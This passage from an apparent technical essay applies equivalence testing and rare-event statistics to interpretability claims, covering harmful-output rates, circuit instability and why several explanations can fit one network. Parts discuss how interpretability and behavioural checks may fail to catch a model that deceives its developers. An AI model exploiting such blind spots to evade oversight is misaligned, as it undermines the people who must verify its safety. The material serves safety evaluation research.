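This is pessimistic for rare events. If the reduced model gives the harmful answer one time in a million, a direct calculation shows that the original can't give it twice as often unless the average KL is at least 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats. But a divergence of 10 nats on one input in 25 million would push the average above that figure, so nobody could verify on a normal test set that the average is below it. Harmless differences in wording would also push the average above it.

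### Counting failures

The alternative is to count the harmful event itself. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If no patient had a particular side effect during the 4,000 patient-years in the FDA's draft, the upper limit on its rate would be about one in 1,300 patient-years.

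Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing less than once in a million takes about 3 million. These numbers are optimistic, because a model whose true failure rate is below the limit can still fail the test by chance. A model with a true rate of half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of completing the trials without a failure, and one with a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance.

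Even very low rates of harmful output matter because people use the models so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63 percent of days.

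They also found that one answer per query is a poor guide to what a model might do. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful response. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74 percent got at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

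An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many samples even a very small error rate could have a large effect. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would have at least one answer flagged by mistake. But only 17.9 percent of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, produced a flagged answer. If the judge makes similar mistakes on all the models, its error rate must be below about 1 in 50,000, and a rate that low would explain only a small part of the result for Llama.

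### Estimating rates too low to count

Researchers have several ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of trials. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Asiaee applied the same weighting when searching for failures of a circuit.

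Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each query they measure p, the probability that the model responds with the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For the most dangerous queries, theory suggests a nearly straight-line relationship:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

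In a hypothetical example, the worst 1 in 100 queries have p of at least 0.001, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have p of at least 0.01. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by two thirds, and the straight line implies that every further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have p of about 0.13. Without this extrapolation, a developer who tested 1,000 queries and found none with p above 0.01 would have no warning of this.

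In the misuse tests, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding where to look, but an acceptance rule would need an upper confidence limit on the forecast.

A safety claim has to specify whether it bounds the risk of the worst single query or the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure across all queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the worst query's risk is very low, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

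Another line of work considers still rarer events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark for methods that estimate how often a particular word, or piece of a word, is a small model's top choice for what comes next. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use it for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as six successive one-in-ten chances make one in a million. It works on the model's internal activations and relies on an approximate description of how they vary, so it can be wrong when that description is inaccurate. Its estimates are also hard to check, because the benchmark's true values come from about 4.3 billion runs per input distribution, and an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four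 times in that many runs.

Sampling may not be the only option. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output directly from its weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with the distribution of inputs and approximate the distribution of activations layer by layer. For some networks, this was over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and the advantage was greater for rarer events.

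Analyzing the weights could in principle support claims that no feasible number of trials could support. So far the method works for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its guarantee covers the average error over many such networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular one.

All these methods estimate how often a single model does something. To test a mechanistic hypothesis, researchers would have to use them to estimate how often the original and reduced models disagree, such as when the original model answers a harmful request that the reduced model refuses.

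### Working backwards from the claim

The claim that a particular mechanism accounts for a model's refusals has no natural equivalence margin until someone decides what the claim will be used for.

In an invented example, a company's assistant receives 2 million requests a year for phishing emails. It refuses nearly all of them but complies with about 1 in 1,000. The company doesn't trust software to tell a real refusal from a disguised answer, and its staff can't read 2 million replies. It therefore plans to run a reduced model, containing only the proposed refusal mechanism, on each request. Staff will read the assistant's reply only when the reduced model complies. The margin follows in six steps:

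1. **Harm.** The assistant writes a usable phishing email and nobody reads it first. This happens when the original model complies and the reduced model refuses.
2. **Tolerable amount.** The company estimates that each missed email does $400 of damage, and it will accept $80,000 of damage a year. That allows 200 misses.
3. **Exposure.** With 2 million requests, 200 misses is a rate of 1 in 10,000.
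4. **Cost of the opposite error.** When the original refuses and the reduced model complies, a member of staff reads a harmless refusal, which costs $2. Another $80,000 pays for 40,000 of these, or 2 percent of requests.
5. **Endpoint and direction.** The company counts the two kinds of disagreement separately and sets an upper limit on each. If it compared only the overall refusal rates, the errors could cancel.
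6. **Sample size.** By the rule of three, the limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 requests without a miss.

The sixth step can be improved by testing more requests. The original would comply with only about 30 of those 30,000 requests, and a miss is possible only on those 30. If the reduced model's true miss rate is half the limit, it has a 22 percent chance of passing. The company could instead run the original on 300,000 requests, find the 300 or so that it complies with, and run the reduced model on those. It could then accept up to 20 misses, because the upper limit for 20 is about 29 in 300,000. A reduced model with half the permitted miss rate would then have a 92 percent chance of passing.

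To check for the opposite error, the company can run the reduced model on 3,000 randomly chosen requests that the original refused. If the reduced model complies with 45 or fewer, the upper limit on this error rate is below 2 percent.

Someone also has to identify the phishing emails among the 300,000 replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000 would add about as many false cases as there are real ones. The 2008 guidance told companies to have an independent committee classify heart events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. People could likewise check the flagged replies without knowing what the reduced model did.

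A suitable control is a rule that always predicts refusal. The assistant writes a phishing email in response to 1 request in 1,000, and the rule misses all of these. That is ten times the limit, so the test should reject the rule. But if the assistant complied with only 1 request in 20,000, the same rule would pass. The company would then already be within its limit without reading any replies, and passing the test would provide no evidence for the mechanism.

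For a worse harm, the required test may be too large to run. If the company could tolerate only one miss every ten years, the limit would be 1 in 20 million, and the rule of three would require 60 million requests. The company should then say that it can't support the claim by counting failures, rather than choose a margin it can meet.

### Unequal margins for the two errors

In the phishing example, the limit on missed harm is 200 times tighter than the limit on false alarms, because a miss costs 200 times as much. Missed harm also warrants a tighter limit because it is harder to notice. Staff see every false alarm, so they will soon notice and can correct the reduced model if it produces too many. But nobody reads the replies it wrongly clears, so those errors can continue until someone is harmed. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts, warning that underestimates give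 developers a false sense of security.

Asymmetric margins require little change to the statistics. TOST already consists of two tests, so one can use a margin of 0.0001 and the other 0.02. The error rates can differ too. For 99 percent confidence that the miss rate is below the limit, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. EMA says that equivalence margins for drugs usually have to be symmetric, but those trials aim to show that two treatments are interchangeable. A company that relies on an explanation to catch harm doesn't have that reason to treat the two errors alike.

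The weight given to each error can also determine which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu score estimates of rare probabilities with a formula that has an adjustable penalty, α. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, the penalty for estimating p when the truth is q is

∫ (t − q) t^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

which they then rescale so that errors about rare and common events count alike. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the low estimate costs 6.7 and the high one 1.4.

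Under the even-handed score, the proposed method beat its strongest rival on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, the rival won because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the rival despite its bias.

Even when overestimates are preferable, they need a limit. A reduced model that complied with every request would never miss a phishing email, but staff would have to read all 2 million replies. It also wouldn't explain when the full model refuses.

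### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that this may not hold. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

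Suppose that 0.1 percent of the test requests are in a language the model knows poorly. A test of 30,000 requests includes about 30 of these, so even if none fail, the failure rate in that language could be as high as 10 percent. If the company then launches in a country where 5 percent of requests are in that language, those requests alone could produce an overall failure rate of 0.5 percent, which is 50 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

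One precaution is to tighten the margin. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment can be at most k times the rate in the test. To allow for k = 10, a company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would test against 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 requests without a failure.

A company can also test risky groups separately, with a limit for each. The FDA similarly requires minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. Its advisers also noted that results from trials full of high-risk patients might not apply to everyone else. A company that oversamples a risky group therefore has to weight the groups by their expected shares in deployment to get an overall rate.

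Neither precaution works against people who search for inputs that make the model fail. They can send a one-in-a-million input as often as they like, so k has no upper limit. A low failure rate on random requests is no evidence about what an attacker can find.

A developer could handle unpredictable changes by using two margins, like the two limits in the 2008 guidance. It could accept an explanation under a loose margin for a small release, then require the explanation to meet a tighter margin on real requests before expanding the release. This suits harms that are tolerable in small numbers, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, the evidence from real use could come too late.

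### Interpretability in safety cases

A developer could present this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes these as reports that argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have neglected lessons from those industries, and work through a case about deception and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Their definition ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". An explanation tested on one set of inputs therefore can't support a safety case for a different use without further argument.

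An equivalence test would be only one step in the argument. In the phishing example, the test supports the claim that staff will see all but 200 of the emails a year. The company still needs evidence that staff recognise a phishing email when they read one, and that the $400 estimate is about right. The same applies to system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. A statement there that researchers found the mechanism behind refusals is hard to use unless it comes with the inputs, the interventions and the largest error consistent with the data.

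Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can provide assurance. Sharkey and colleagues think it promises greater assurance, because someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs. That would overcome the main weakness of testing on samples, though they say the field still has much work to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that ordinary safety training and testing may fail against a model that deceives its developers. But it also says it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to compensate, and warns that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

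Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is more pessimistic, arguing in the post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that proving a negative is very hard. Researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and nobody knows whether they would have to understand 90 percent of a model or 99.99 percent to be sure.

In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader suggested a way to deal with the part of a model that researchers don't understand. If they understood 99.9 percent of the model, they could run only what they understood and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. The developer would then deploy the reduced model. Its resemblance to the original would matter for performance, and the safety argument would depend on the parts people understand.

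Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied. Nanda doubted that even the understood part would be safe, because a reconstruction can carry information that its human description leaves out. Lost performance is also a problem, as it was when GPT-4 ran with an autoencoder's reconstruction in place.

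Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful as one of several imperfect checks, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. How much it adds depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models and an interpretability method misses 50 percent. If the failures are independent, both miss only 5 percent. But if the interpretability method misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the combined miss rate stays at 10 percent. A developer who claims the lower figure has to show that the failures are independent, which requires trying both methods on dangerous models.

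## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

In the phishing example, the company set its limits before it ran the test. If it had tried several ways of counting misses and kept the one that passed, the limits would have meant much less. The 5 percent error rate of an equivalence test applies to a single planned analysis. If a hypothesis lies exactly at the margin, a researcher who can choose among ten independent analyses has up to a 40 percent chance of finding one that passes. Real analyses of the same circuit overlap, which lowers this chance, but researchers usually have far more than ten to choose from.

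### What regulators want in advance

The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) tells companies to write a protocol before the trial begins that sets out the design, the main analysis and, generally, a single primary endpoint. Redefining that endpoint after learning which patients got which treatment is almost always unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess.

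EMA also warns against changing what a trial is meant to show. If a company's drug fails to beat an existing one, the agency says it is rarely acceptable to claim instead that the drug is no worse. The company will probably not have set a margin beforehand, and patients who stopped taking their pills may have made the two drugs look alike.

The FDA distinguishes confirmatory trials, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory trials, where researchers may choose the hypothesis after looking at the data. Exploratory trials add to the evidence but can't formally prove that a drug works. Most circuit research is exploratory in this sense, because researchers revise the circuit as they see its scores. This is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but accepting the hypothesis requires a separate test.

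The plan also has to define the quantity that the test will estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. According to the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the variable measured on each patient, the summary across patients, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping treatment. In the earlier example where half the patients stopped taking their pills, the correct difference in cure rates depends on the estimand. It was 10 points among everyone assigned the drugs, but would have been 20 if everyone had kept taking them.

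For a circuit, the estimand specifies the original model, the exact reduced model, the population of inputs, the endpoint measured on each input, and how to summarize that endpoint across inputs. It also needs a rule for handling awkward inputs, such as those the original model gets wrong.

Small details of the analysis can decide whether a circuit passes. Suppose the original model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 94 percent. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 80 and 150 percent, which average 115 percent. If the circuit has to score between 90 and 110 percent, it passes only under the first calculation.

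### The choices open to an analyst

Someone who searches for a circuit and then scores it has to choose at least the following:

- what to ablate (components, the connections between them or whole paths) and what to put in its place
- which corrupted inputs, meaning altered prompts with a different answer or none, supply the replacement activations
- which metric to use, and how to average it
- how large the circuit may be, or what score it must reach
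- which prompts to use, and which random seed picks the sample

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They varied the method on the indirect object circuit, whose published score was 87 percent. The original test ablated whole heads, although the hypothesis was about particular connections between heads. Ablating those connections instead, at the word positions named in the hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100 percent. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated every word position instead of only the named ones. The score rose when they averaged the replacement activations over more sentences.

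The scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores can arise when the original model gives the two names almost equal logits, because the calculation then divides by almost zero. Specifying the plain difference in logits in advance would avoid this problem.

Some of these choices change what is being estimated, so two analysts who use different ablations may disagree because they are answering different questions. Miller and colleagues examined a small compiled network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, whereas it can be left out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Earlier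 researchers had defined the correct circuit with zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and their three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and adapted all three methods to work on connections, each method recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports scores for indirect object circuits that keep 5 percent of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on the filler sentences scored 0.33 on the ordinary ones, higher than the 0.07 of the circuit found on the ordinary sentences themselves. These scores are all far below the full model's score of 1, so neither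 circuit would pass a serious test.

### Repeating the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would change with another sample. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by picking examples at random with replacement, and reran the circuit search on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three tasks and three models, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing 72 percent of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.80, with one of the tasks left out.

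Part of the variation comes from the network itself, because a connection's effect differs from input to input. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation rose above the mean.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a task about completing a span of years, one configuration found 28 connections in a Llama model and another found 10, with only 3 in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of inputs, so a test based on that error rate could not have distinguished them. On the indirect object task, two configurations found the same six connections but gave error rates of 69 and 82 percent, presumably because they used different kinds of replacement activation to score the circuit.

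Any sensible equivalence test would reject a circuit with error rates that high, so it matters little that another search might have found a different one. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tried four search methods and found that each could produce several high-quality circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They add that instability doesn't prove that a task has several valid circuits, since more data or better approximations might remove some of it.

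### Mahale's grid of 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would tell a regulator the same thing. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which Mahale quotes as covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A provider might want to include a circuit in that documentation.

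Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and took every option from published software. The plan combined seven search objectives, 22 pairings of ablation and corrupted inputs, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts into 1,540 searches. Applying four metrics and three size thresholds to each search gave 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time because of a bug in the software, which left 15,840.

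In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the behaviour is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. It was 73.2 percent, compared with a maximum possible 88.9 percent for the nine different statements that occurred.

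The plan set 20 percent as the threshold for calling the claims unstable. Standardising any one choice left the flip rate far above it:

| Choice held fixed | Options that ran | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted inputs | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
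| Seed (sample of prompts) | 5 | 73.1% |

Circuit size has a larger effect than any of these. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the network. The most common statement (41 percent) was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The next most common (28 percent) was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, which they are as explanations of where the behaviour happens. But both could be true as descriptions of the circuits, because a network's ten most important connections could lie in late layers while most of the top 10,000 lie in early ones.

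Differences in size also explain most of the finding that a typical pair of circuits overlaps by only 4 percent. Mahale's counts imply that in 47 percent of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap can't exceed 4 percent, whichever connections they contain.

The fairest comparison is between circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement. The flip rate is then 27.1 percent (95 percent interval 25.5 to 28.6), much lower than 73.2 percent but still above the threshold. Random circuits had a higher flip rate on the same comparison, 38.2 percent, so the searches do find something real.

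One objection is that different circuits may carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues. Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 percent of examples, but chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement. However, some of the circuits barely worked. Their accuracy was as low as 51 percent at some sizes, whereas GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99 percent of the time. Just over half of the 7,561 circuits were also found using a metric that rates a circuit by the damage done when it is removed, not by how well it works alone. For an acceptance rule, it would be more useful to discard every circuit that fails a fixed equivalence test and then calculate the flip rate among the rest.

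### The filability rule

Mahale also proposes a rule, which is not part of the Act, for when a provider may file a claim based on a circuit. The provider declares every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The claim is "filable" at tolerance α if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of the analyses. Mahale set tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent, so even the loosest required a share of at least 80 percent. The most common statement accounted for 41 percent of the analyses, or 73 percent in the coarsest version, which allowed only two possible statements.

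Like an equivalence test, the rule puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim. The regulator also doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But the loosest tolerance is quite permissive. If 80 percent of analyses agree, two drawn at random still differ at least 32 percent of the time, which is above Mahale's threshold for instability.

The rule also favours vague claims. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave a single statement, so a provider who considered only those sizes would have perfect agreement. Random circuits of the same sizes also gave a single statement. The rule therefore needs a control like those for assay sensitivity, in which random circuits must fail.

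The result also depends on which analyses the provider declares. Researchers in other fields run all the defensible versions of an analysis and call this multiverse analysis. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that there is no single correct multiverse and that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. A provider could also raise the agreement by leaving out the options that disagree.

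All of this comes from one model and one task, and Mahale says the flip rate could be higher or lower in larger models. Mahale commits to a smaller replication on another model, Pythia-160m, with the criteria for success already fixed.

### Agreement on a test and agreement on a hypothesis

Prespecification prevents researchers from adjusting the test of a given hypothesis after seeing the results. Once a researcher has fixed the circuit, the estimand and the margin, whether the hypothesis passes depends only on the data, and another researcher who follows the same plan should get the same answer apart from sampling error.

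Kadu and colleagues predicted that a circuit found with one family of interventions would do much worse under another, and they registered two requirements in advance. The circuit had to score at least 0.85 under its own family, and the score had to fall by at least 0.25 under the other, in both directions. The result missed the criteria, and they reported it as a failure. Without the registered thresholds, they could have called a smaller drop a success.

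*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that if researchers fix a numerical threshold beforehand, they can't quietly weaken a claim that misses it. The paper credits such thresholds with several of its most useful findings, including that attribution patching, the kind of fast approximation many circuit searches rely on, ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

Fixing the plan does much less to make different analysts reach the same hypothesis. Two analysts could each register a careful plan, choose different ablations and find different circuits, and both circuits could pass. If both used the same endpoint and margin m, the two reduced models' average scores would differ by less than 2m, but the circuits might share few connections. A shared standard would reduce the disagreement, although Mahale's table implies that standardising one choice is not enough. Analysts could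 also agree on a poor standard and all find the same wrong circuit.

An engineer who wants to predict a model's outputs can use either circuit, but a company that tells a regulator the behaviour comes from the late layers needs to know whether other analysts would reach the same conclusion.

### Why the test needs new data

A circuit found by search needs to be tested on inputs the search didn't use. In the loss example, with 400 inputs, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a margin of 0.05, suppose a search produces 100 unrelated candidates, each with a true difference of 0.06, so all of them should fail. Each has about a 1 percent chance of passing TOST by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is about 65 percent. If the researcher picks a candidate that passed and tests it on 400 new inputs, it again has only about a 1 percent chance of passing.

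*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software package for circuit research, already separates search from evaluation in its own studies. Their standard setup was to search on 256 examples, evaluate on 256, and repeat the search on three resamples to measure stability. This evaluation set is slightly smaller than the 309 inputs that the loss example required.

Testing a circuit on new sentences may not be enough if they have the same structure as the old ones. The indirect object sentences share 15 templates, and a circuit fitted to those templates will also do well on new names, so researchers should hold out whole templates.

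Collecting new data doesn't correct a misleading score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes pairs of equally large circuits in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. The paper attributes this to the ablation, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The analysis plan should therefore include at least two kinds of ablation.

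### A one-page protocol

The following sketch is an illustration for a researcher who has found a circuit by search and wants to rely on it.

1. **Claim.** State what the circuit explains, on which inputs, whether that includes the model's mistakes, and what the explanation is for. Attach the list of components or connections so that nobody can add to it later.
2. **Reduced model.** Specify what the test ablates, at which word positions, and where the replacement activations come from. If the claim is about connections, ablate connections.
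3. **Inputs.** Describe the population and keep the test templates apart from those used in the search. Say what happens to inputs that the original model gets wrong.
4. **Endpoint.** Choose one main endpoint and write out its formula, including the order of averaging.
5. **Margin.** Give the number, say whether it applies in both directions, and derive it from the intended use.
6. **Controls.** Name at least one wrong hypothesis that the test must reject under the same conditions.
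7. **Analysis.** Fix the sample size, the confidence level, the code and any rule for stopping early.
8. **Other defensible choices.** List a few alternative ablations and metrics, and say whether the circuit has to pass with those too. If the claim is about where a behaviour happens, repeat the search on resampled data and report how often the claim changes.
9. **Reporting.** Publish the confidence interval, the controls and every departure from the plan, whatever the result. If the circuit fails and the researcher revises it, the next test needs new inputs.

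Drug companies can't easily run a whole trial in secret and then register it, because a trial takes years and many patients. An interpretability researcher might run the test in an afternoon, see that the circuit passes, and register the plan the next day. Mahale ran a small part of the grid before locking the plan and disclosed the results, but a reader has to take such statements on trust, because a timestamp on the plan doesn't show what was run before it. It would be safer for someone else to write the test sentences after the researcher has registered the circuit.

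## What passing the test does not establish

If a circuit passes a test that the researcher registered in advance, on sentences that someone else wrote, then the reduced model behaves much like the original. This does not establish that the circuit is how the network does the task, because a different circuit might also have passed, and so might a different account of the same circuit.

Drug regulators don't face this problem, because nobody claims that a generic explains the original drug. A mechanistic hypothesis, however, describes a model, and the test compares that description with the model. Researchers in other fields have tested descriptions this way for decades.

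### Precedents in forestry and psychology

In *Model validation using equivalence tests* (2004), Robinson and Froese objected to accepting a model just because its predictions don't differ significantly from field measurements. They instead applied an equivalence test to a model of forest growth. A model that passes such a test predicts growth to within the margin, but its explanation of why the trees grow may still be wrong.

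Psychologists have studied this gap in structural equation modelling, which explains correlations between variables by proposing which ones influence which. In 1996, MacCallum, Browne and Sugawara described a "test of not-close fit", whose null hypothesis is that the model fits poorly. Their measure of misfit, the RMSEA, allows for the model's complexity. The model passes if the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval for the RMSEA is below the margin of 0.05.

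Suppose that in one model, stress causes poor sleep and poor sleep causes mistakes at work. If the correlation is 0.6 between stress and poor sleep and 0.5 between poor sleep and mistakes, the model implies a correlation of 0.3 between stress and mistakes. The same correlation follows if mistakes cause poor sleep and poor sleep causes stress, or if poor sleep causes both stress and mistakes. All three models fit any set of correlations equally well, so they pass or fail together, however large the sample. MacCallum and colleagues warned in 1993 that published models often had many equivalent alternatives, which researchers rarely discussed.

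An experiment that improved people's sleep could distinguish the three models. The first predicts fewer mistakes, the reverse model predicts less stress, and the third predicts both. Interpretability researchers can run such experiments on any part of a network, so they might seem able to tell competing models apart.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

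They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks that either only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, and tested them with interchange interventions. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Tightening the margin can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all have perfect scores.

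The number of circuits is high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answer, 0 or 1, so its raw output could differ considerably from the full network's. A test that measured the distance between the two outputs might reject many of the 85 circuits. But the problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one explanation of the first kind.

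Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were free for each gate. Language models learn many tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility but think someone needs to demonstrate it. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

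Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments either, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Hypotheses that permit the same swaps

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two functions that give the same output on every input, because it uses the functions in a hypothesis only to decide which inputs it may swap. Such functions permit the same swaps and so get the same score. As *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out, a hypothesis with a single node that "sorts the list" passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort.

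A reader replied that the test leaves the algorithm open only within a node. Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges them, so a more detailed hypothesis could give each sorted half its own node. The activation for the first half of 3, 1, 4, 2 should then be interchangeable with the activation for the first half of 1, 3, 8, 9, because both halves sort to 1, 3. Quicksort instead separates the smaller numbers from the larger ones. In a network that used quicksort, the same component would probably also carry information about 8 and 9, and the swap would make the output wrong. Adding detail therefore rules out more alternatives, although the method inside each smaller node remains open.

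Redwood Research also notes that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If the angry messages in the test data are also the only ones in capital letters, the hypothesis that a component detects anger permits the same swaps as the hypothesis that it detects capitals. Their predictions differ only on messages with one feature but not the other, such as a friendly message in capitals or an angry one in lower case.

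The untested inputs may be the ones that matter for a safety claim. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". A researcher can reduce this risk by adding test inputs that separate the hypothesized feature from an alternative, but has to think of the alternative first.

### Maps that do the network's work

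An interchange intervention requires a rule for where the network stores each variable. In the shapes example, the rule assigned each variable to four neurons. Researchers now often let a variable spread across a whole layer. They search for an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. They then swap the coordinates that hold the variable and convert back. The map is usually linear, and in practice it is a rotation of the activations.

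Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
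- The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can convert them to the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

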